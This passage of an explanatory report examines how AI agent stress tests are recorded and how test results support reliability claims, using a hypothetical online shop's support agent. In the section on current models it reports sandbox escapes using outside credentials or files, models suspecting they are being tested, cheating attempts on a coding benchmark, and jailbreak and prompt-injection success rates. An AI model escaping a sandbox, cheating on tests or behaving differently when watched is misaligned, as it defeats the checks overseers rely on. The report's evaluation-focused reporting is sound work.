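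There is still little evidence that the protocol improves AI tests. Carro and colleagues demonstrate it on five existing studies, which they fitted to the protocol afterwards, and one hypothetical case. These examples show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but they can't show whether registering a plan would have changed what the researchers did or reported. The argument for the protocol relies mostly on experience in other fields, where preregistration tends to reduce false positive findings.

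A plan should also specify what the testers will do with the result. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state which results would prove their conclusions wrong, whether they decided this in advance, and how much time they allowed for interpreting the results before release. The shop had decided that staff would take over refunds during outages if success under tool faults fell below 80%. The result was 70%, with the whole confidence interval below the threshold, so the shop can't easily argue afterwards that 70% was good enough.

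Testers also need to keep the tasks they use to improve an agent separate from those used for the final test. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70% to 80% of the available tasks to adjust prompts and settings and 20% to 30% for the final test, with a handful more for early experiments. If the shop's engineers had rewritten the system prompt after studying failures on the same 200 requests, the 97% would probably overstate how well the agent handles new requests.

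### Making records comparable

A buyer comparing ten agents has to find the same details in ten records, which is slow if every company uses its own layout. Every Eval Ever is a shared data format and a public collection of evaluation results. According to *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), it can hold overall scores and results for individual test items, and it has converters for the output of several widely used testing programs. It also records whether the developer, an outside party or both together ran the evaluation.

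Reuel and colleagues combine this data with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and trace each score to a specific measurement. For example, they trace a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" to its accuracy on one part of the MATH-500 benchmark. The same approach would suit stress tests. The shop could record its nominal, reworded and tool-fault results as three separate parts of one test, so that nobody thinks the 97% covers all three.

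However, the format was not built around stress tests. To judge whether someone could reproduce a result, Reuel and colleagues look mainly at five fields from Every Eval Ever: the temperature, a setting that limits the choice of words, the maximum output length, the prompt template and the reasoning setting. All five could be identical in the shop's nominal and tool-fault trials, so a reader with only these details could not explain why the success rate was 97% in the first and 70% in the second. The shop would also need to record the condition, its level and a link to the recipe.

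Records can also be incomplete even when they share a common format. Reuel and colleagues collect what they can automatically and accept partly filled records because, they note, developers have not widely adopted documentation that requires filling in new forms by hand. This is a sensible way to get more records, but the easiest details to collect aren't always the most important. For example, software that copies the temperature from a log can't work out why the shop left out requests with photos. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before and during a test, such as pilot runs and changes of plan, to preregistration and other linked documents.

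### How far official guidance goes

Official guidance covers much of what should be recorded, but it concentrates on ordinary tests of what a model can do. In January 2026, NIST released a draft guide, AI 800-2, for organisations that run automated benchmarks on language models and agents. The accompanying announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST accepted comments until 31 March, and the international network's guidance in July still referred readers to the initial draft.

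The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It recommends documenting the test's settings and suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*, highlights internet access as an especially important setting, because a model may find the answers online. NIST also wants evaluators to report their uncertainty and limit their claims to what the benchmark tested. The shop's one-line announcement doesn't do the latter, because it applies a result from tidy requests and working tools to all requests.

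For stress tests, the draft is less specific. It focuses on measuring capabilities, though NIST says that many of its practices also apply to robustness. It also acknowledges that prompt formats and conditions in the test environment can change results in ways that the statistical analysis doesn't capture. Princeton University researchers asked NIST to go further. They made two main requests that affect the test record:

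- **Repeated runs:** evaluators should run every task several times and report how much the results for each task vary. In the researchers' reading, the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.
- **Perturbation results:** evaluators should vary the wording of requests, the data formats and the condition of the tools, and report how performance changes.

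The researchers asked NIST to adopt much of their framework, including its four dimensions of reliability, but NIST could accept both requests without adopting the rest. The shop's record reports five trials per task and separate results for two kinds of stress, without combining them into an overall reliability score. The researchers also want developers to say whether a claim is about an agent that works alone or under a person's supervision. In their example, an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one.

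The network's best-practice document is more detailed about logs and settings, but it leaves out agent tests, attacks and the interpretation of results. The network's members say that many of the practices apply to agents anyway, and they direct readers who test agents to NIST's draft and the Princeton study, among other sources. The document gives an evaluator with a small budget little help in choosing which fields to record, because the network considers it an open question which practices to prioritise.

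The STREAM checklist comes closer to covering stress conditions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under alternative testing conditions, along with the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. But they wrote the first version for benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, where a high score indicates danger and the main worry is underestimating the model. They expect that others could extend it to different subjects fairly easily. A version for customer-service agents would need fields they had little reason to include, such as the fault rate and the share of faults that reached the agent.

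In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the real-world effects of whole AI systems, including agents. In November it released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for superintelligence, and "uplift" usually means how much an AI system improves people's performance on a task. TEVV-Athlon is probably more useful to the shop because it covers whole systems, and the shop's failures can come from its database or refund rules as well as from the model.

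Carro and colleagues explain that developers who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must use state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the systemic risk in question. According to the network's summary, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires these evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

Each of these requirements depends on different parts of the test record. Internal validity means the result reflects what the testers meant to measure, so a reader needs to know what they held constant and how accurately they scored the trials. External validity means the result also holds in real use, which depends on how the tasks and the nominal baseline compare with actual requests. Reproducibility depends on having the prompts, software, model version and logs. A developer could meet the reproducibility requirement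 with a test that barely resembles real use, so a buyer should check the evidence for external validity separately.

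## How complete are the records that are published?

Few published results include all the basic settings of the test. Reuel and colleagues measured this in June 2026 using the data behind their Evaluation Cards, which then covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. The results formed 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and 96.5% of these lacked at least one basic field.

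For an ordinary test, the only basic fields are the temperature, which was missing from 93.9% of combinations, and the maximum output length, which was missing from 95.6%, so at least 89% lacked both. For a test of an agent, Reuel and colleagues also look for the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no agent result included either. If the online shop published its results this way, a reader wouldn't know that the support agent had ten minutes per request.

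### How the researchers chose the fields

Reuel and colleagues began with 748 papers and kept 52 from 2020 to 2025 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations from them. The team also interviewed 12 people, mostly in North America, who run evaluations or use the results, and asked what they needed to know and what was usually missing. The final list has 28 fields, each likely to appear in a published document. The 96.5% comes from the much shorter list of basic fields.

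A result can include every basic field and still be impossible to repeat. The short list of basic fields leaves out hardware, for example, although Anthropic found that a memory limit could change a coding score by 6 points. A field may also be blank because testers couldn't control the setting, as is often the case with the temperature of a reasoning model.

### What the audit can't see

The audit covers only results that came through converters for common testing programs, copies of public leaderboards or direct contributions. It misses records kept only in a company's own archive, and settings that appear in a PDF but not in the leaderboard entry that someone copied. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the results they have probably differ systematically from the ones they lack. English-language benchmarks and the most advanced models are overrepresented.

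In 180 cases, the audit found that both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported on the same model and benchmark. On average, the developers' entries contained 0.0% of the basic fields, compared with 16.6% for the outside evaluators' entries. Reuel and colleagues conclude that records are less complete when developers report on their own models. They may be right, but the average of zero is probably due partly to how results enter the database. Software can copy the settings from an outside evaluator's log, while a developer's score may come from a table in an announcement. The comparison is therefore good evidence that users of the database learn almost nothing about developers' settings, but weaker evidence about what developers wrote down.

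The audit's figure for benchmark documentation should also be interpreted with care. The median benchmark was 10.7% complete, equivalent to three of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching benchmark card, an automatically generated description that fills in most of the fields. Among benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card were 93% complete and those without one were 11% complete. The median benchmark has no card, and some benchmarks without cards may have a detailed paper that no software has processed yet.

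The audit also can't show how often testers report a fault rate or a rewording level, because Reuel and colleagues didn't design its fields for stress tests. Testers who leave out the temperature seem unlikely to routinely publish a full description of the faults they inject, but nobody has counted how many do.

### When two organisations test the same model

Missing settings would matter less if readers could compare several organisations' tests of the same model, but they seldom can. Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party. Developer-only results were most common for agentic benchmarks, at 15.1%, and rare for safety benchmarks, at 0.8%.

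How often the overlapping results disagree depends on the denominator. Reuel and colleagues flag scores that differ by more than 5%. Of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% had a difference that large. In 181 groups, several organisations scored the same model on the same metric, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of these groups (51.9%). The two rates probably differ so much because most of the 900 pairs don't include two scores on the same metric. The 51.9% is the better guide to how often comparable scores disagree, but it describes a tiny and unrepresentative part of the data.

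Some of the disagreement may come from the database itself. In a check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software that matches different names for the same thing was right for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some scores grouped together may come from different tests. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

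Chance could explain other cases, because the 5% threshold doesn't account for sampling error. The erratic agent described earlier has a 70% chance of success on every task. Two runs of it over 100 tasks would differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time, even if nothing had changed. Over 10,000 tasks, a 2-point difference would be very unlikely by chance, but the audit wouldn't flag it. A better threshold would depend on the number of tasks and runs, so the published record would have to include both.

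### Three model reports from 2025

A model report, also called a model card or system card, is the document a developer publishes with a model. Reading these reports directly avoids missing details that never reach a database. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked three reports against STREAM, the checklist for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out between April and June 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time. The developers weren't trying to satisfy STREAM, because it didn't exist yet.

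For most of the tests, two researchers scored the reporting separately. The whole team then settled any disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met in part or in full by at least one report, and eight of those were met in full. Each report alone met far fewer. The Claude 4 report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test about laboratory protocols but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks.

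None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Reed and colleagues draw attention to three things missing from all of them:

- an example of a test question
- full details of how the testers prompted and equipped the model
- a statement of what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong

The reports also left out different information about the same test. All three developers used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find problems in laboratory procedures. Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and possibly matched them on the other three. Beating experts is much more worrying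 than beating older models, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test.

A report can also state a condition without making its effect clear. OpenAI noted that each of its multiple-choice virology questions had a single correct answer, and reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work.

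This comparison covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It leaves out attacks by human testers and doesn't show how well the same companies report tool faults or reworded requests. McCaslin also helped write STREAM, so the comparison isn't an independent check on whether the checklist covers the right things.

### What the public learns about current models

Robustness results for the newest models still reach the public with large gaps. The examples below come from news coverage and published extracts. The full reports, such as Google's 217-page safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, may fill some of the gaps, but many buyers will only see a summary.

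Help Net Security reports the result for Anthropic's model in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) and the result for Google's model in *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). The AI newsletter writer thezvi quotes the highlights of the system card for OpenAI's model in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

| Field | Claude Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
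|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Used credentials or files outside its sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios | Resistance to jailbreaks got worse, and OpenAI then adjusted the model | No prompt injection succeeded |
| Stress condition | A deliberately weakened sandbox | Not described | Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark |
| Number of tasks or attacks | More than 1,800 scenarios | Not given | Not given |
| Trials or attempt budget | Not given | Not given | Not given |
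| Failure definition | Given | Not given | Given in outline |
| Comparison | Four other Claude models | No figures | Gemini 4 Argon, 0.7% |

Anthropic's result is the easiest to interpret. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping from the sandbox, an isolated workspace. Mythos 5.1 escaped in 21% of scenarios and Mythos 5 in 39%, so the drop to 3.1% is far too large to be chance. The difference between 3.1% and Opus 5.5's 3.3% could easily be chance. If Anthropic ran 1,800 scenarios once each, the 95% interval around each of these two figures extends about 0.8 points either way.

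The word "most" leaves some doubt about the size of the problem. If 60% of the tasks required an escape and all the escapes happened on those tasks, the rate among them would be about 5%. The two newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this, since readers can now weigh it against the 3.1%.

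It is harder to tell which product the result describes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). When Fable blocks a request, the customer gets an answer from Opus 4.8 if the subject is cybersecurity, or from Opus 5 if it is biology. A Mythos result on either subject may therefore be a poor guide to what Fable customers receive. The outside evaluator METR tested an early version that was better at AI research than the model Anthropic released, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. thezvi also asks what biology result would have led Anthropic to move the model into a higher risk category, which is close to the missing statement that Reed and colleagues looked for in 2025.

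OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing that its new model resists jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its own restrictions) less well, since companies have little commercial reason to announce this. But the highlights omit the size of the decline, the kinds of attack and the result after the adjustment. The last of these matters most to customers, since they use the adjusted model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* is more precise about capability, reporting that Sol, the cheaper model, came within 0.5 points of Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost, with both at maximum effort.

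For Gemini 4 Carbon, "every attack" could mean 50 attacks or 5,000. If Google tried 100 independent attacks and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 attacks, the limit would be about 0.3%. The 0.7% for Argon is also hard to interpret, because Gray Swan's public tracker lists a success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks for the same model. The lower figure may count single attacks, or it may come from a different set of attacks.

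Readers can sometimes work out part of what is missing. The same article reports that Carbon attempted to cheat in 0.4% of cases on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks. One attempt in 66 runs would be 1.5%, so Google must have run the tasks several times. If it ran every task equally often, it ran each at least four times, and with four runs each, 0.4% would be one attempt in 264 runs.

Some test conditions are published, and they can change what a result means. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* reports that Neon scored 12.8% on a coding benchmark called SWE-sweep with a basic scaffold and 39.0% with Google's own. A reader who saw only the higher score would get the wrong idea of what the model can do in other scaffolds. The same announcement describes Neon's fabrication rate as Google's lowest yet but doesn't give the rate.

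Safeguards can affect results as much as the scaffold does. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when two layers of protective software were on. With them off, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for Sonnet 5, so Opus 5 was the weaker model without that protection. Neither rate matches a whole number of scenarios out of 129, so Anthropic was probably counting individual attempts, but the article doesn't include the number of attempts. According to the summary at the front of Anthropic's system card for the newer Opus 5.5, the agent tests ran without the extra safeguards used in production.

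### Why developers leave conditions out

The risk of misuse is the most serious reason for withholding details. The usual answer, which STREAM recommends, is to publish a summary and give the sensitive details to an outside body. Developers have tried parts of this. Reed and colleagues note that several already share details of their tests with organisations such as national AI safety institutes, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the scope of its redactions. When Reed and colleagues scored the 2025 reports, they were willing to count a withheld detail as reported if a third party had vouched for it.

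This arrangement works only if the outsiders see the right material. METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2, which shows that even an evaluator with privileged access may not be testing what customers get. The risk of misuse justifies withholding only a few entries, because an attacker learns very little from the number of trials or the share of tool calls that failed.

Developers also worry that published test questions will end up in training data, where later models will see the answers. Newer models increasingly suspect when they are being tested, and detailed descriptions of test scenarios could make the tests easier to recognise. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example, with sensitive parts blacked out if necessary, and keeping the rest private. OpenAI has published a partly redacted example before, but none of the three 2025 reports contained one. Anthropic's Claude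 4 report described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but without an example, readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple recall or the ability to plan.

Trade secrets justify withholding only part of the record. The online shop may have spent months refining its system prompt, and it could reasonably keep the text from competitors. But it can still publish the prompt's version number, so that buyers know when the prompt changes. The success rate under tool faults isn't a trade secret just because publishing it might embarrass the shop.

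Developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure just before release, which limits how much they can record. But many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found would take minutes to fill. The number of questions in a benchmark, for example, is usually in the paper that introduced it. Automatic logging already records most settings. Reuel and colleagues still found the basic fields mostly empty, so the remaining problem is largely getting the logs published and into a shared database.

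More documentation can't easily answer the objection that nobody reads it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review of Google's 217-page safety report, thezvi complains of scores with no way to tell what they meant. The review also accuses Google of switching the comparison between two older models so that Argon always came out ahead. Both kinds of problem can occur in a document of any length. Developers would help readers by listing a fixed set of conditions beside each result and using the same comparison model throughout, unless they explain the change.

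Reuel and colleagues have built a website along these lines that shows the same machine-readable record in two ways. A policymaker might read in the summary view that nobody documented how the model was prompted, while the research view lists the missing settings. The people they interviewed were generally positive, and the policy head of a non-profit said the site saved a great deal of time. But the researchers recruited the interviewees through their own networks and haven't yet systematically studied how people use the site.

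They also worry that developers will present a complete record as proof of a good test. A company could fill in all 28 fields for a badly designed benchmark, so the site gives no grades or pass marks. That seems wise, though it removes one incentive for developers to fill in missing fields.

The arguments for secrecy apply to a fairly small part of a test record. Attack texts, most test questions and some prompts can reasonably stay private if someone outside the company can inspect them. None of the five reasons justifies leaving out the model version, the stress level, the number of trials, the attempt budget or the failure definition. For the shop's agent, these details fit into a short paragraph.

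## How do recorded conditions support a reliability claim?

In the online shop's test record, the support agent succeeded on 97% of clearly worded requests, 88% of hurried ones and 70% of requests when a fifth of tool calls failed. All three results are from one week in November 2026. A reliability claim is about requests that customers haven't sent yet, so the shop needs an argument connecting the test results to future use.

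The argument consists of a result, a premise and a claim. The result is what happened in the test under the recorded conditions. The premise links those conditions to real use, for example by stating that 8% of customers write hurriedly and that the hurried requests in the test resemble theirs. The claim can cover only what the result and the premise support. The shop left requests with photos out of its test, so the claim has to leave them out too, however well the agent handled text-only requests.

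The premise needs the most attention when the result comes from a stress test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Testers looking for faults deliberately pick difficult cases, but estimating a failure rate requires knowing how common each kind of case is.

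The number of faults a test finds is a poor substitute for that rate. Zhao recalls a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years. Over 50 years, removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten.

### Writing the argument down

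A reliability case is a written argument that sets out the claim, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it holds. Pan and colleagues advise engineers to write one before they give a system more autonomy. They fill one in for the self-driving cars described earlier, and believe the same headings would work for agents. The shop's case might look like this:

| Heading | The shop's entry |
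|---|---|
| Intended function | Answer questions about orders and issue refunds within policy |
| Operating envelope | Text-only requests from customers who aren't attacking the agent, December 2026 to February 2027. At most 8% are hurriedly worded, and at most 2% arrive while a fifth of tool calls are failing |
| Failure definition | The database ends in the wrong state, the agent skips the identity check, its last message misinforms the customer, or it hands over to staff unnecessarily |
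| Metric | Share of requests completed, weighted by how common each condition is. The claim is at least 92% |
| Test evidence | 3,000 trials of version 5.3 on 200 requests from September, under three conditions |
| Monitoring | Staff check 200 random conversations a week. Software counts requests, tool calls and failed calls |
| Limits and refresh | No claim about photos or attacks. Retest after any change to the model, prompt, tools or refund policy, or if real use moves outside the envelope |

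These entries cover the three parts of the reliability triangle, and they also tell a reader when to stop relying on the claim.

A case also needs a rule for deciding whether the evidence is good enough. In Zhao's invented example, the operator of a billing-support service will accept it only if the 95% upper confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the operator can't accept the service yet. The result doesn't prove that the service is too unreliable either.

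About 670 independent conversations with 12 failures would produce these numbers. If failures continued at the same rate, the operator would need about 1,400 conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%. It should commit to that number before testing again. If it checks the bound after every few conversations and stops as soon as the bound falls below 2.5%, it will accept bad services more often than a 95% confidence level implies.

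A written case can still have false premises. Zhao acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the proposed method as a whole, and a company could fill in every heading with guesses. But writing the guesses down lets a critic find them. For the shop, the obvious entries to question are the 8% and the 2%, because the prediction depends on them and the test did not measure them.

### Weighting each condition by its share of real use

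An operational profile lists the share of a system's real use that falls under each condition. The idea comes from software engineering, where Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, describes it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system and recommends using it to decide where developers should spend their effort. In slides from Musa (1999), the profile of a telephone service begins with answered voice calls without a pager (18% of operations), unanswered voice calls without a pager (17%) and fax calls (15%).

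With a profile and a success rate for each condition, the expected success rate is a weighted average:

expected success = Σ (share of use × success rate)

The table applies this to the shop's three results under two possible profiles. The contributions are in percentage points.

| Condition | Success rate | Share in profile A | Contribution | Share in profile B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
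| Clear requests, tools working | 97% | 90% | 87.3 | 60% | 58.2 |
| Hurried requests, tools working | 88% | 8% | 7.0 | 30% | 26.4 |
| Clear requests, tools failing | 70% | 2% | 1.4 | 10% | 7.0 |
| All requests | | 100% | **95.7%** | 100% | **91.6%** |

The agent and the test results are the same in both profiles, but the expected failure rate almost doubles, from 4.3% in profile A to 8.4% in profile B. The shop's claim of at least 92% is reasonable under profile A and probably false under profile B. The best repair also changes. Clear requests account for most failures in profile A because there are so many of them. In profile B, hurried wording and failing tools account for nearly four-fifths of failures.

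The shop would learn more from studying its traffic than from running more trials. Switching between profiles A and B changes the weighted average by 4.1 points, while sampling error is at most 1.8 points either way under A and 2.4 under B.

The gap looks wider over a series of requests. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. If requests are independent, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 42% under profile A and 17% under profile B.

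Their tests of real models also show how much the profile can matter. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions and 55.2% on a set of multiple-choice ones. Its weighted average falls from 87% to 59% when the multiple-choice share of use rises from 10% to 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, the same change lowers the average only from 89% to 85%. Something about the test may have held GPT-4o back, since the smaller GPT-4o mini scored 82% on the same multiple-choice questions. The researchers invented the profiles for illustration. Zhao is an author of this study too, so the two papers are not independent support for the approach.

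Weighting also lets testers run extra trials in rare conditions. If the shop had drawn 1,000 trials in the proportions of profile A, only about 20 would have involved failing tools, too few to measure a success rate well. Instead, it ran 1,000 trials in each condition. The plain average of all 3,000 is 85%, which doesn't match the success rate for either profile, but the weights correct for the extra trials in rare conditions. Zhao notes that this works only if the test covers every condition in the claim and the testers know how heavily they sampled each one.

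The conditions also mustn't overlap, but real ones often do. Suppose 30% of requests are hurried, 10% arrive while tools are failing, and the two are unrelated. Then 3% of requests meet both conditions, a combination the shop never tested. If all of those requests failed, the expected success rate would be 89.8%. If they succeeded as often as clear requests with failing tools, it would be 91.9%. The shop could publish this range or run a few hundred trials of the combination.

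The opposite mistake is to count a condition twice. If the baseline requests had kept the customers' original wording, hurried messages would already have lowered the 97%, and giving them a separate weight would lower it again. The record shows that staff rewrote every baseline request in clear sentences, so a separate weight does not count hurried messages twice. It also means that the 97% applies to 90% of use only if the customers in that 90% write as clearly as the staff did.

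A large effect in a stress test doesn't show how often the condition that caused it occurs in real use. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, moved an older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A company using that model would still need to know how often its customers use the formats that lower its accuracy.

Companies can use their logs to estimate the shares of common cases, and collect extra data on rare but serious ones. Where the logs contain too little data for a single estimate, Zhao suggests using a range of plausible profiles. The shop could then claim only what holds across that range, so it would have to lower its 92% figure if profile B is plausible. It can also check the profile by comparing the predicted success rate with the next month's results.

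### How many trials does a claim need?

How strongly a test with no failures supports a reliability claim depends on the number of trials. Butler and Finelli use a formula for this in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

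To find a 95% upper limit, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%, so the shop could claim a failure rate under 1% for the conditions it tested. Claiming a rate under 0.5% would take 600 trials without a failure, and claiming one under 0.1% would take 3,000.

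With one failure in n trials, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n, so 300 trials would support only "under 1.6%", and the shop would need about 475 to get back to "under 1%". If the shop fixes the fault behind the failure, it has a new version of the agent and should start counting again.

The rule applies separately to each condition. If all 300 trials had clear requests and working tools, they would give no upper bound on the failure rate when the payment service is down.

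### Running the same tasks again

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and repeated runs of the same task usually aren't independent. If the shop runs 20 tasks 15 times each and all 300 runs succeed, the rule usually doesn't justify claiming a failure rate under 1% for customer requests in general.

The steady agent described earlier shows the problem with that. Its result on each task never changes, so after the first run of a task, the other 14 add no information. The shop would have only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit on the share of similar tasks that the agent always fails would be about 14%. For the original 20 tasks, "under 1%" may still be fair.

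*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the testers could have used. The two estimates may be nearly identical, but generalised accuracy has the wider confidence interval because the testers might have picked easier or harder questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's announcement of the publication, some pairs of the 22 language models tested could differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

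A reliability claim about future customers needs generalised accuracy. Its uncertainty has two sources, which the shop can separate because it recorded the number of successes for each task:

variance of the estimated success rate = (B + W/m) / N

Here N is the number of tasks and m is the number of runs per task. B measures how much the true success rate varies from task to task, and W measures how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task. From the shop's nominal results, B is about 0.009 and W about 0.020. More runs shrink only the second term:

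| Nominal test | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | ±2.4 points |
| 200 tasks, five runs each (the shop's test) | ±1.6 points |
| 200 tasks, unlimited runs each | ±1.3 points |
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | ±1.1 points |

The shop would have learned more about how the agent would handle new customers from a thousand different requests than from any number of runs on its 200. The repeated runs were still useful because they measured the agent's consistency. If new tasks are easy to write, the shop should add tasks first and then repeat as many as it can.

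Keller and colleagues recommend the generalised linear mixed model, a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. It often gives narrower intervals than simple averages but requires more assumptions about the data. It can also separate variation between runs from variation between questions. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning questions. On questions about small tables of data, their results were more consistent from run to run but varied more from question to question, rather like the steady agent's. On questions about logical fallacies, the pattern was closer to the erratic agent's.

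The shop drew its 200 tasks at random from September's traffic, so its estimate generalises to text requests like September's. An estimate from a public benchmark of customer-service tasks may generalise only to other tasks its designers might have written, and these "similar questions" are not necessarily the ones that customers ask.

Trials can also depend on each other because they use the same server, hit the same software fault or run on the same day. If a provider has an outage during the test and 30 trials fail together, the shop has observed one outage and knows little about how often outages happen.

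### Claims about very rare failures

Testing alone soon becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so an engineer testing one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure. Even with 10,000 copies, the expected wait would be 114 years.

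Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no other information should expect after a clean test. If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it runs for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 without one, but only a 9% chance of another 10,000. To have an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours, an observer would first have to see a billion.

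A good record with earlier products gives only limited support to a claim about the next one. By another formula that Littlewood and Strigini use, if all of a company's last n products met their target, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an agent's last eight versions all met their target, the next has a 90% chance of doing so. The formula assumes that the new version resembles the old ones, which is doubtful after a change of model.

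AI developers have one advantage over aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testing faster than real time can make very strong claims feasible for systems that receive few inputs, but they warn that checking each answer often takes longer than producing it. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible. The main doubt is then whether the test software and the scoring are trustworthy.

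Scoring is already a problem at the shop's scale. To claim fewer than one wrong refund per million requests, the shop would need three million clean trials. If its scoring script detected only half of the wrong refunds, it would need six million, and it would have to know that the script missed half. Staff found two false passes in a sample of 100 trials, so the shop is far from being able to make this claim.

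Littlewood and Strigini never proposed a fixed limit on what testing can establish, and in 2011 they said it would be absurd to set one limit for all systems. Testing can support the shop's claim of 92%, and probably a claim of 99.9% on a narrow task. For much rarer failures, the shop would do better to prevent the damage by other means, such as the software that already blocks refunds above €200.

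### Can a harsh test stand in for ordinary use?

Makers of electronic components get around the long wait for failures with accelerated life testing, for example by raising the temperature. NASA describes the aim as producing the same failure mechanisms as normal use, but in less time. The makers then need a formula for how much time the heat has saved, and the usual one is the Arrhenius equation:

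acceleration factor = exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

The temperatures are in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin), and the activation energy Eₐ expresses how strongly heat speeds up the failure process. Suppose a maker tests a chip at 125°C (398.15 K), customers use it at 55°C (328.15 K), and the activation energy is 0.7 eV:

(0.7 / 0.00008617) × (1/328.15 − 1/398.15) ≈ 4.352

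exp(4.352) ≈ 78

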